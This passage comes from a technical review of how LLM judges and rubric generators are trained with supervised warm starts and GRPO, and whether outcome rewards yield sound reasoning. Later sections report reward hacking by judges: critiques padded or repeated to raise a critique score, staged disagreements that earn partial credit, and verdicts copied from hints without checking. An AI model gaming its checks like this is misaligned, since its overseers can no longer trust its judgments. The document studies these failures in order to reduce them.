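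The gain from filtering is harder to interpret because the filter uses the labels of the test questions. GPT-4o wrote its principles to score these same answers. If it favoured the better answer in one attempt, the principles from that attempt may reward that answer's particular strengths, so keeping them may leak information about the label. A judge in real use has no labels to filter by, so the filtered rows show how much well-chosen principles could help rather than the gain to expect in practice.

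DeepSeek-GRM's principles are better evidence, because it wrote them without knowing the label. They raised GPT-4o's score by 2.0 points on hard chat and 2.3 on IFEval, while GPT-4o's own principles had no effect. GPT-4o was the judge in both cases, so if the difference is real, it must come from the content of the principles, though on hard chat it amounts to only about nine of 456 pairs. DeepSeek-GRM had also read both answers before writing the principles, so they may partly reflect its opinion of those answers as well as a general standard.

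A judge can have good criteria and still reach the wrong judgment. Liu and colleagues read ten wrong judgments from each benchmark and found that the criteria were right in most cases. The judge failed mainly because it couldn't assess complex answers or lacked expert knowledge, though badly chosen weights sometimes changed the result.

In one example, DeepSeek-GRM judged the same pair of programs three times and applied the same criterion differently. Both programs compute a number sequence, but one wrongly adds an extra term. Each time, the judge put correctness first, with a weight of 40%. In two judgments, it found the faulty line and preferred the correct program by 9 to 5 and 10 to 7. In the third, it also called the correct line a mistake and gave both programs an 8. In two of the three outputs, the judge broke down its scores by the four general criteria in the prompt instead of the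 ones it had just written.

If this had been a training example, the tie would have received a reward of −1 and the other two judgments +1. With these three as a group, the advantages would be −1.41 for the tie and +0.71 for each of the others. Training would then have made the correctness criterion less likely in the tie's output and more likely in the other two, although it was equally sensible in all three. Accidents like this slow down learning about which criteria are good.

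RM-R1 offers one more comparison, though a loose one. Its versions that start from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 get a shorter prompt, which asks for a verdict and doesn't mention rubrics or task types.

| Size | RM-Bench, with rubric prompt | RM-Bench, short prompt | RMB, with rubric prompt | RMB, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.2 | 72.4 | 66.4 | 55.1 |
| 14B | 76.1 | 81.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
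| 32B | 79.1 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 69.8 |

Judges with the short prompt score higher on RM-Bench at every size, and at 32 billion parameters most of their lead comes from mathematics and code. Judges with the rubric prompt score higher on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. This fits the idea that criteria help more when the quality of an answer depends on several things than when the answer is either right or wrong. But the two groups began with different training, which alone could explain the pattern.

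### Training a separate rubric writer

Several projects from 2026 use one model to write the rubric and another to judge with it. This makes it possible to reward a rubric for its effect on a judge that isn't changing at the same time.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a system with a rubric generator and a judge. Both models first learn by imitating synthetic rubrics and judgments. Reinforcement learning then trains them in turns. While the generator stays fixed, the judge earns one reward for matching the preference label and another for following a format that requires it to address every rubric item before it decides. Then the judge stays fixed while the generator learns to write rubrics that lead the judge to the right verdict. If both changed at once, the reward for the same rubric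 could rise or fall just because the judge had changed.

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) adapts the alternation to pointwise judging. The generator writes several rubrics for an instruction, and the frozen judge scores the preferred and rejected answers separately under each one. A rubric earns a reward if the preferred answer scores higher, and the generator must also keep its rubrics short and free of repetition. This stage needs only ordinary preference pairs and no stronger model to label the judgments.

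An invented example with the sickle-cell question shows how this kind of reward works. The generator writes four rubrics, and the judge scores answers A and B under each:

| Emphasis of the rubric | Score for A | Score for B | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy | 5 | 8 | 1 | +1 |
| An explanation of every symptom | 4 | 8 | 1 | +1 |
| Number of symptoms listed | 9 | 7 | 0 | −1 |
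| Relevance to the question | 8 | 8 | 0 | −1 |

Training makes the first two rubrics more probable and the last two less probable. The second earns as much reward as the first because it happens to separate these two answers, even though the user asked only for the symptoms, not for an explanation of each. A good answer surely needs to be relevant, but relevance becomes a less probable criterion because both answers are relevant.

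*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) addresses this problem directly. Its system, ReVeR, trains a generator with GRPO against a fixed judge. If $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the judge's scores for the preferred and the rejected answer, a rubric $R$ earns

$$r_G(R)=\mathbf 1[\text{valid}]\cdot\mathbf 1[S^+>S^-],$$

so malformed rubrics, ties and reversed scores all earn zero. The generator sees only the instruction. It can't tailor a rubric to one of the answers in front of it, as DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 can, because there are no answers in front of it. The preference enters only through the reward.

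A generator that never sees the answers can still learn the wrong criteria. If people who ask medical questions tend to prefer longer explanations, it can learn to demand explanations for every question. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* therefore treats telling two answers apart and staying faithful to the task as separate goals, and measures both. A test that counts only correct verdicts would miss a generator that gets better at telling answers apart but becomes less faithful to the task.

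*CDRRM* (2026) derives rubrics from preference data without reinforcement learning. A teacher model compares the two answers in a pair and turns their differences into criteria. A smaller generator learns to imitate these rubrics, and a judge learns from justifications the teacher wrote using them. This is simpler than training two models in alternation, but the generator is trained to match the teacher's rubrics even when a different rubric would guide the judge better.

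### Criteria for one judgment and rubrics for a whole training run

Developers also attach a fixed rubric to each prompt before they train an answering model. During training, a judge marks every answer against its prompt's rubric, and the marks become the answering model's reward. The rubric is then part of the task, like an exam's marking scheme, and people can read and correct it before training begins.

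DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write criteria for each judgment, and these may differ from one judgment to the next. This does little harm in a pairwise judge, since it applies the same criteria to both answers. DeepSeek-GRM likewise scores all the answers in a prompt by one set of principles.

Consistent criteria matter more when a judge sees answers one at a time. J1's pointwise prompt has the judge write new criteria for each answer. Suppose an answer deserves 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. A judge that weights them 60 to 40 should give it 7.4, and one that reverses the weights should give it 6.6. If the policy's reward for the same answer varies by that much, a slightly worse answer can easily score higher.

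A trained rubric generator can connect the two uses because it can write one rubric per prompt, which the judge can reuse for every answer. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest writing and storing DeepSeek-GRM's principles in advance, mainly to save computation. But their judge would have to write the principles for a known set of answers, and a policy in training keeps producing new ones.

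## Does the judge need a supervised warm start?

A warm start is supervised training on written judgments before reinforcement learning. In the sickle-cell example, only the judge with a warm start put accuracy in its rubric. Another model usually writes those judgments, however, and the judge may learn that model's mistakes. On benchmarks, a warm start seems to add little. Reinforcement learning without one produced most of the total gain in both RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM. J1 and JudgeLRM never used one.

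The four systems began reinforcement learning from three kinds of model:

| Starting point | Systems | Supervised training beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | J1, JudgeLRM | None on judgments |
| Model trained on written judgments | RM-R1 (Qwen2.5 versions) | 8,700 judgments by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 |
| | DeepSeek-GRM | 186,000 judgments by DeepSeek-V2.5, mixed with 1.07 million general instruction examples |
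| Model trained on general reasoning | RM-R1 (distilled versions) | 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, not specific to judging |

DeepSeek-GRM needs the general examples because it starts from the pretrained version of Gemma-2-27B, which has not yet learned to follow instructions.

### How the written judgments are made

RM-R1's warm start is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the output of a stronger one. The training text $y$ is the stronger model's reasoning followed by the label, and the judge minimises

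$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log r_\theta\big(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}\big)$$

Distillation trains the judge to give each token $y_t$ of the teacher's judgment a higher probability, given the tokens before it. This can teach the judge reasoning that it would never have produced, whereas GRPO can only reinforce text that the judge has written itself.

Claude wrote the first attempts because it did well on easier tasks and its judgments took safety into account. o3 rewrote the attempts that needed it. Chen and colleagues found o3 better on hard tasks but too inclined to favor helpfulness over safety. The stage is a single pass over the 8,700 judgments in batches of 128, or 68 updates. By comparison, one pass of reinforcement learning over RM-R1's 64,000 pairs involves 448,000 judgments.

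Liu and colleagues call their warm start rejective fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V2.5 judges each example three times, and the filter keeps the correct judgments only if at least one of the three was wrong. If the model is right with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the filter keeps an expected $3p-3p^3$ judgments per example. That is 1.1 judgments for an example the model gets right half the time, 0.5 for one it gets right nine times in ten, and 0.3 for one it gets right one time in ten.

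Hinted sampling reveals the best answer in the prompt and can add one more judgment per example, which helps cover difficult examples. For examples from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, the hint also includes how strongly people preferred the better answer.

A hint can lead to the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues noticed. In an invented example, two solutions to an equation end in $x=4$ and $x=6$, and the hint is that the second is better. The model can write "Answer 2 solves the equation correctly, while Answer 1 makes an error" without solving the equation. This judgment passes the filter, and the judge learns to call a solution correct without checking it. The judgments that o3 rewrote for RM-R1 could have the same fault, since o3 also had the correct verdict.

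Hinted judgments still helped on average. Without any written judgments, the supervised model scored 66.1% over the four benchmarks. Adding only hinted judgments raised this to 67.4%, adding only unhinted ones to 68.0%, and adding both to 68.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may explain why the hinted judgments helped less. If so, their disadvantage should be greatest on pairs with a checkable answer, but on PPE Correctness the model trained on hinted judgments did slightly better than the one trained on unhinted ones (58.6% against 58.2%). The two sets may also have differed in size.

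### What each stage adds

Both projects tested their judge with each stage alone and with the two combined.

| Training | RM-R1 (32B), RewardBench | DeepSeek-GRM (27B), average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85.8 | 66.1 |
| Warm start only | 89.0 | 68.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 90.8 | 68.7 |
| Both | 91.4 | 69.9 |

The gains from the two stages overlap a lot. In RM-R1, the stages add 3.2 and 5.0 points separately, but only 5.6 together. In DeepSeek-GRM, they add 2.7 and 2.6 separately, but only 3.8 together. The judge can evidently learn from rewards much of what it learns from written judgments.

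Chen and colleagues draw a different conclusion from RM-R1's results. They write that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient and only "slightly improves" performance on hard chat and reasoning, but in their table it raises these two scores by 7.2 and 8.1 points, even with the plainest prompt. The judge trained this way averages 89.5%, which is 1.9 points below the full RM-R1, but 1.3 points of that gap come from the rubrics and task types in the full model's prompt. With the same prompt, the warm start adds 0.6 points, about the size of the standard error.

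They also write that the warm start improves performance "across all axes", but the breakdown doesn't support this:

| RM-R1 (32B), same prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| Warm start, then reinforcement learning | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 |

With the warm start, reasoning accuracy falls by 1.1 points and chat accuracy rises by 3.0, or 11 of 358 pairs. The average over the three parts other than chat drops by 0.1. The model scored 95.8% on chat before any training. Pure reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy on easy chat somewhat, and the warm start prevented most of that loss.

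The comparison has two other weaknesses. The judge without a warm start also earned a reward for correct formatting, so the runs differ in more than one way. The test also covers only RewardBench. The warm start may matter more on RMB, where the judge scored 72.0% after the warm start and only one point more after reinforcement learning. The ablation doesn't include an RMB score for pure reinforcement learning, which would settle the question.

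The DeepSeek-GRM results are somewhat better evidence for a warm start. Training on the written judgments before reinforcement learning raised the score by 2.0 points on RewardBench, 1.5 on PPE Preference, 1.0 on RMB and 0.4 on PPE Correctness. But Liu and colleagues were more surprised by how well the judge did without this step, and they stress the importance of reinforcement learning.

General instruction data mattered more than either kind of written judgment. Removing it from the supervised stage cut the average from 68.8% to 63.3%, twice the loss from removing all the written judgments. J1 and JudgeLRM benefit from such data because they start from models that other developers have already tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek-GRM's supervised stage took 19.2 hours on 128 A100 processors, compared with 15.6 hours for reinforcement learning, though most of the supervised examples had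 nothing to do with judging.

### Do small models need it more?

Chen and colleagues argue in RM-R1 that weaker models often fail to find good rubrics and convincing reasoning for chat through reinforcement learning alone. This is plausible, because GRPO can't reinforce a criterion that never appears. Suppose a small judge mentions medical accuracy in one judgment out of 200. If GRPO samples a group of seven judgments for each pair, only 3% of groups contain the criterion. If a warm start teaches the judge to mention it half the time, 99% of groups contain it, and GRPO can reinforce it if it helps.

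A model may never reach the correct answer to a hard math problem, but a pairwise judge chooses between only two verdicts, so even a poor judge produces some correct judgments to learn from. This may be why pure reinforcement learning works better for judges than the argument about rubrics suggests.

RM-R1's ablation covers only the 32-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't test the claim about small models. Other projects show that small models can learn without a warm start. Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter JudgeLRM, and its agreement with human labels on PandaLM rose from 68.5% to 77.7%. Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising its RewardBench score by 16.2 points, from 69.5% to 85.7%. The 70-billion-parameter J1 gained 7.9 points from a much higher start. The smaller J1 is slightly ahead of the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which had a warm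 start and scored 85.2%.

RM-R1 reports one result that points the other way. JudgeLRM averages 64.3% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, while the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 averages 73.9%. Both models come from the Qwen2.5 family, but their training data differs. JudgeLRM learned from GPT-4's scores and RM-R1 from preference collections that resemble the benchmarks more closely, so the warm start may explain little of the difference. None of these comparisons changes only the warm start in a small model.

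### Training without a warm start can become unstable

The training curves are stronger evidence for a warm start than the final scores. Chen and colleagues recorded judgment length and reward while training the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 with and without a warm start.

Without a warm start, the judgments grew steadily longer as the judge learned to reason, but the reward dropped sharply near the end of training. With a warm start, the judgments started long, shortened for a while, and then lengthened again, while the reward rose smoothly throughout. JudgeLRM, which also has no warm start, showed the same steady lengthening.

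Chen and colleagues suggest that overfitting may have caused the drop. That would be unusual, because a model that overfits normally keeps a high reward on its training data and does worse on new data. A breakdown in the output seems at least as likely. That run also had a format reward, so malformed judgments would lower its reward even if the judge's verdicts were as good as before. RM-R1 also used a KL weight of 0.001, far below the 0.08 that kept DeepSeek-GRM stable. A stronger KL penalty might have prevented the drop without any written judgments.

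Each curve comes from a single run, so it's hard to know how often this happens. Late instability also does limited harm if the trainers save copies of the judge during training and keep a good one. Whitehouse and colleagues select J1's models by their accuracy on RewardBench, which guards against late instability but slightly inflates J1's scores on that benchmark.

### Starting from a reasoning model

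RM-R1's distilled versions skip the supervised warm start on written judgments. They start from models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, so Chen and colleagues trained them with reinforcement learning alone. The table shows the distilled versions' lead, in percentage points, over the Qwen2.5 versions with a warm start.

| Test | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | −5.1 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
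| RM-Bench, mathematics | +16.9 | +15.1 | +11.6 |
| RM-Bench, code | +1.6 | +8.9 | +7.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | −2.6 | −3.8 | −1.1 |
| RM-Bench, safety | −7.3 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| RMB | −11.3 | −0.7 | −3.2 |
| Average of the three benchmarks | −4.7 | +1.8 | +0.3 |

At 7 billion parameters, the distilled version averages 69.2% and the other version 73.9%. At 32 billion, they are nearly equal, at 81.5% and 81.2%. At every size, the distilled versions are much better at judging mathematics but worse at judging chat. A reasoning model, even a small one, is therefore probably the better starting point for a mathematics judge.

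The small distilled version does badly on almost everything else. On RewardBench, it matches the other version on reasoning but trails it by 8.4 points on hard chat and 6.8 on safety. This may be because DeepSeek built its 7-billion-parameter distilled model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, and the two larger ones on general Qwen2.5 models. The poor result therefore doesn't show that small reasoning models make poor judges in general.

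The versions also differ in their prompts and in the amount of reinforcement learning data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model. Still, RM-R1's small, targeted set of 8,700 judgments is about 1% of the size of the 800,000-example set used to train the distilled models, and the judges built from the two sets perform similarly on average at 14 and 32 billion parameters.

General reasoning alone also doesn't make a model a good judge. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 without training it to judge. It scored 73.7% on RewardBench, 12 points below J1, and 30.5% on JudgeBench, slightly below the ordinary Llama model.

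### Inherited errors and lost variety

A judge that imitates a teacher can also learn the teacher's habits. Chen and colleagues warn that distilled judges often overfit to patterns in the training data, and RM-R1's appendix proves why filtered judgments make this more likely.

The proof compares a sound rule for judging with a shortcut that usually gives the same verdict. Let $\alpha$ be the share of examples that survive the filter, $\varepsilon$ the share of survivors on which the shortcut fails, and $d$ its failure rate among the discarded examples. Over all examples, the shortcut fails with probability

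$$\delta=\alpha\,\varepsilon+(1-\alpha)\,d$$

If the shortcut fails more often on discarded examples than on kept ones, $\delta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. For instance, a filter might keep 75% of the examples, and the shortcut might fail on 4% of those and 40% of the rest. Then $\delta$ is 13%. By abandoning the shortcut, the judge would improve by 4% in supervised training on the kept examples and by 13% in reinforcement learning on all the examples.

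This is a good reason to follow a warm start with reinforcement learning, but it describes RM-R1 poorly, because o3 rewrote the judgments that Claude got wrong and so kept the hard examples in the data. The proof fits DeepSeek-GRM's filter better, although hinted sampling puts some of the discarded examples back. The proof also assumes that the labels always follow the sound rule, which is false when the annotators are biased.

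DeepSeek-GRM's scores are consistent with the idea that reinforcement learning corrects shortcuts learned from a teacher. Its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs rose from 79.2% after the warm start to 83.8% after reinforcement learning, while its accuracy on the other three parts changed by about a point or less. However, RM-R1's judge without a warm start also gained most on reasoning, even though it had no teacher's shortcuts to unlearn.

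The KL penalty can make inherited errors more persistent, because it pulls a warm-started judge back towards a model that imitates the teacher. If the teacher always favoured confident answers, the judge is penalised for moving away from that bias. This hardly matters with RM-R1's tiny KL weight, but it could with DeepSeek-GRM's larger one.

A warm start might also reduce the variety that GRPO depends on. Suppose two judges are both right in 70% of their judgments, but the first is right 70% of the time on every pair, while the second is always right on 70% of the pairs and always wrong on the rest. With four judgments sampled per prompt, as in DeepSeek-GRM, the first judge would produce a mix of right and wrong verdicts in 75% of its groups and the second in none, so only the first could improve. Training on one teacher's judgments could push a judge towards the second pattern, though sampling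 several judgments per example, as Liu and colleagues do, should help preserve some variety.

The available figures don't show a collapse in the variety of judgments. After both stages, DeepSeek-GRM gained 2.7 points from combining eight judgments of each example, compared with 1.5 points after the warm start alone. Combining identical judgments would have gained nothing. But Liu and colleagues scored the version trained without written judgments on single judgments only, so their results don't show whether it would have kept more variety.

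## Can a judge be rewarded for a right verdict reached for wrong reasons?

A pairwise judge that guesses is right half the time, and its lucky judgments earn the same reward as informed ones. Suppose a judge knows the better answer in 40% of cases and guesses in the rest. It is right in 70% of cases, 40% from knowledge and 30% from luck. So 43% of the rewarded judgments (30/70) are guesses, and training also makes the reasons written in them more probable.

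Luck matters much less in mathematics problems with open-ended answers than in pairwise judging. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess is right once in a thousand tries. A model that solves 40% of such problems and guesses the rest would earn less than 0.2% of its rewards by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* points out that developers often drop true/false and multiple-choice questions from mathematics training for this reason. A pairwise judge's whole task, however, is to choose between two answers. If the judge can tell which answer is better in 40% of pairs and guesses the rest, requiring the right verdict with the answers shown in both orders would lower the share of rewards earned by luck from 43% to 27%, provided the two guesses are independent.

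GRPO can make the problem worse when the judge is certain about some pairs and guesses on the others. Its verdicts on the pairs it knows are unanimous, so they have zero advantage and only the guesses change the weights. In practice, a judge probably notices a pair's decisive flaw on some attempts and misses it on others, so the same group contains both informed and lucky verdicts.

### How often are the reasons wrong?

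*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, by a team at Alibaba, measures how often judges reach right verdicts for wrong reasons on HelpSteer3, a set of preference pairs with annotators' explanations of their choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each judge's critique against the human one. Among right verdicts, the critique failed the check in 26% of cases when Gemini 2.5 Pro was itself the judge, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On 500 problems from MATH, right answers rarely came from invalid solutions.

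*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unsound critique in which a user writes that a presentation went terribly because they froze. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic answer has a bulleted list. To count such cases, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference judgment for each pair and check whether the judge's critique covered the decisive reasons.

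Two judges with similar accuracy can differ a lot by this measure. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 built on Qwen2.5 was right on 75.1% of HelpSteer3 pairs, and 33% of those right verdicts had unsound critiques. The distilled version was right on 73.2%, and 51% of those verdicts had unsound critiques. The first version had the warm start on written judgments and the rubric prompt, either of which may have helped.

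Both studies count a critique as sound if it agrees with a reference. A critique that gives a different good reason is counted as unsound, so the true shares of unsound critiques may be lower. The choice of reference also matters. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share of unsound critiques on HelpSteer3, at 6%, but it also wrote the references and checked the critiques against them.

### Should sound reasoning win anyway?

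Accidental rewards for bad reasoning should average out over many pairs. Suppose the judge has a 40% chance of finding the decisive flaw in each attempt and otherwise guesses. It is then right 70% of the time, so GRPO gives each right judgment an advantage of about +0.65 and each wrong one −1.53. Training therefore favours finding the flaw, because judgments that find it always get +0.65, while guesses are right only half the time and average −0.44.

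*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) presents a theorem that rewarding only the final answer implicitly encourages correct reasoning. It also reports that, from early in training, this reward made models more likely to produce solutions in which both the answer and the reasoning were correct. However, these models were solving problems, and lucky answers are rarer in problem solving than in judging.

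The averaging argument fails if a superficial feature predicts the labels better than sound reasoning does. Suppose preferring the more neatly formatted answer matches 80% of the labels, while careful judging matches only 75% because the pairs are hard and some labels are wrong. Training then favours the formatting habit. If careful judging improves to 85%, it receives more reward than the habit, but a judge that rarely judges carefully at the start of training may learn the habit first.

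The argument also requires the verdict to depend on the written reasons. If a judge settles on answer B while reading and then writes a justification, the verdict and the reward are the same whether the justification is good or bad.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether this happens in models that solve puzzles and other tasks with checkable answers. They did not test judges. They cut off a model's reasoning after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, forced it to answer, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. The causal importance of the reasoning is

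$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far the probability after $k$ tokens differs from the probability after all of them. If the model has made up its mind before it starts writing, the probabilities barely change and the score is close to zero. A second measure, sufficiency, checks whether another model reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does when it also sees the question.

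Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 tasks, rewarding only its answers. The causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and the sufficiency of its reasoning fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason first. The model apparently learned those tasks without needing its written reasoning, so better reasoning would have earned little extra reward. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, training with reasoning gave accuracy 18 points higher than training without it.

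This suggests that outcome rewards improve reasoning when the task requires it. A judge may well be able to compare two condolence letters at a glance, but probably can't find a missing number base in a long solution that way. Yu and colleagues also preferred tasks with several options to binary ones, so the tasks in the study had more possible answers than a pairwise judgment.

Two projects trained judges on verdicts alone and then examined their reasons. In one, Lai and colleagues trained the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models as judges. The 14-billion model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its right verdicts that had unsound critiques rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share also rose by about nine percentage points on each of two other test sets. For the 8-billion model, it changed by only one or two points, rising on some test sets and falling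 on others.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured the share of human annotators' reasons that a judge recovers. This share fell during training on verdicts alone. The available evidence therefore doesn't support relying on the verdict reward to improve a judge's reasons, although a judge that learned to write shorter critiques would also score worse on this measure.

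### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* adds a reward for the critique itself. GPT-5-mini extracts the key arguments from the judge's critique and from the annotator's, then counts how many match in both content and direction. A critique counts as sound if its F1 exceeds 0.5, where precision is the share of the judge's arguments that match and recall the share of the annotator's arguments that the judge found. The reward is

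$$R=\begin{cases}-1&\text{if the format is invalid}\\0&\text{if the verdict is wrong}\\1+\lambda\,R_{\text{process}}&\text{if the verdict is right}\end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 for a sound critique and 0 for any other, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. A wrong verdict earns no bonus, because the critiques behind wrong verdicts were almost always unsound.

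Lai and colleagues use a stricter rule, which gives 1 only if both the verdict and the critique pass and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, of eight judgments, three are right with sound critiques, three are right with unsound ones and two are wrong. With $\lambda=1$ for the bonus, GRPO's advantages would be:

| Reward | Right, sound critique | Right, unsound critique | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
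| Bonus for a sound critique | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Only if both pass | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The bonus rule makes a right verdict reached for wrong reasons slightly less probable instead of more probable, while the strict rule penalises it as much as a wrong verdict. If no critique in the group passes, the strict rule gives every judgment zero and the judge learns nothing, but the bonus rule still trains it towards the right verdict. Under both rules, the judge can also learn from pairs on which all its verdicts are right, if some of its critiques are better than others.

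Only 36,255 of the roughly 164,000 training pairs in the main experiment came with human critiques. For the rest, the team trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the question, the two answers and the judge's critique. Because the judge's critiques change during training, each step first updates MetaRM on the pairs with human critiques and then uses it to score the others. In a smaller experiment with a 7-billion-parameter judge, average accuracy was 55.5% when MetaRM was updated this way and 54.9% when it stayed fixed. Accuracy was 53.5% when the bonus was given only on pairs with human critiques, which the team reports was worse than using no bonus at all.

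The critique reward improved verdicts modestly. The main 7-billion-parameter judge beat an otherwise identically trained version without it on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The paper gives overall averages of 64.8% and 61.6%, a gain of 3.2 points, but the seven scores listed for the full judge average 63.4%, which reduces the gain to 1.9 points.

The critiques seem to have improved more. On HelpSteer3, the judge trained with the bonus used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the judge trained on verdicts alone. It wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers using only a judge's critique. On the coding test HumanEval+, 87.2% of the revised programs were correct when the critiques came from the judge trained with the bonus, compared with 82.3% when they came from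 the judge trained on verdicts alone. Both judges criticised the same answers, so the difference comes from the critiques, though it amounts to only eight of 164 problems.

Wang and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by a score that is higher when the judge lists the annotators' reasons first. Their judge recovered 37% of the annotators' reasons, compared with 25% after training on verdicts alone, and its accuracy was 3 points higher on RM-Bench and 7 points higher on JudgeBench. *Judging the Justification* (2026) compares judgments that share a right verdict and trains the judge towards the one with better-supported reasons. It reports position-consistent accuracy up to 14.8 points above that of the untrained judges, without training on swapped pairs.

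### Rewarding a discussion

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon project, rewards the process without checking any arguments. Its judge, built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, writes a discussion in which several speakers evaluate the answers, debate any disagreement and reach a verdict. The judge first learns to imitate about 8,500 discussions in which separate models reached the right verdict. Reinforcement learning then uses four rewards, for the outcome and for the discussion's quality, efficiency and format. Training normalises each reward separately and gives more weight to those that lag behind a target.

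The first three depend on how the speakers vote. These are the rewards when the speakers agree at once, and when a discussion overturns the initial majority:

| Course of the discussion | Outcome | Discussion | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement at once, right verdict | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Agreement at once, wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority overturned, right verdict | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
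| Majority overturned, wrong verdict | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

These rewards don't remove the incentive to guess. If the judge can't tell which answer is better, a guess with immediate agreement earns 1.5 points on average, before normalisation and weighting. Staging a disagreement in which the speakers overturn their majority earns 1.65, because a wrong verdict then gets partial credit.

In one discussion from the separate models, a bad argument leads to the right verdict. The models compare two short programs, and the second is better because it includes a necessary check that a certain number isn't too small. One speaker initially prefers the first program, then changes sides after hearing that it mishandles negative numbers. But the first program explicitly rejects negative numbers, as the speaker acknowledges while changing sides. If the judge wrote this discussion during reinforcement learning,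 it would earn full marks for both outcome and discussion quality, because a vote changed and the verdict was right.

Removing the discussion reward lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 88.2% on RewardBench and from 87.5% to 84.7% on RM-Bench. Removing the efficiency or format reward lowered it by 2.0 to 2.7 points. All of these versions scored below the 89.5% that the judge reached on RewardBench before reinforcement learning, so the training may be sensitive to its settings. Qian and colleagues don't report a run with only the outcome reward, which would show how much the other three rewards contribute together.

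### The cost of checking reasons

Checking critiques takes time and money. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, it lengthened each training step by 26% for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% for the 32-billion-parameter one, even with the checks running alongside other work. The team also had to pay for GPT-5-mini and needed human critiques to compare against. When asked directly whether a critique was correct, without a human critique for reference, GPT-5-mini agreed with the team's labels on only 49% of 49 examples. Comparing key arguments with the human critique raised agreement to 86%.

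Even that leaves one critique in seven mislabeled. If 30% of right verdicts rest on unsound critiques, and the checker errs equally often in both directions, only about 7% of the critiques that earn the bonus are unsound, but a seventh of the sound critiques miss it. As with wrong labels, systematic errors are more worrying than random ones. A judge rewarded for agreeing with annotators learns to give the reasons they usually write down, and loses reward for noticing a fault they missed.

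A judge can also exploit the check. When the team rewarded recall alone, the judge listed as many criticisms as possible, and its benchmark scores fell. When the team rewarded F1, long training runs led the judge to repeat the same criticism, which raised the critique reward while the verdicts got worse. The team then prompted GPT-5-mini to give zero to any critique that repeats itself.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies that need no human critiques, again only on problem solving. Adding causal importance or sufficiency to the reward improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy. Supervised training on 64 worked examples from a stronger model, done before reinforcement learning, also raised both measures on eight tasks where they had been close to zero. Such a warm start may therefore improve a judge's reasons more than its small effect on benchmark accuracy suggests.

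## Does longer reasoning or repeated judging improve accuracy?

A judge can use more computation to compare a pair of answers by writing one longer judgment, or by writing several that a program combines. Both can raise accuracy, though the gains from repeated judging are much smaller when compared with a fair baseline. Repeated judging averages out random errors, but a judge that usually prefers the longer answer will still prefer it after 32 votes.

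### One longer judgment

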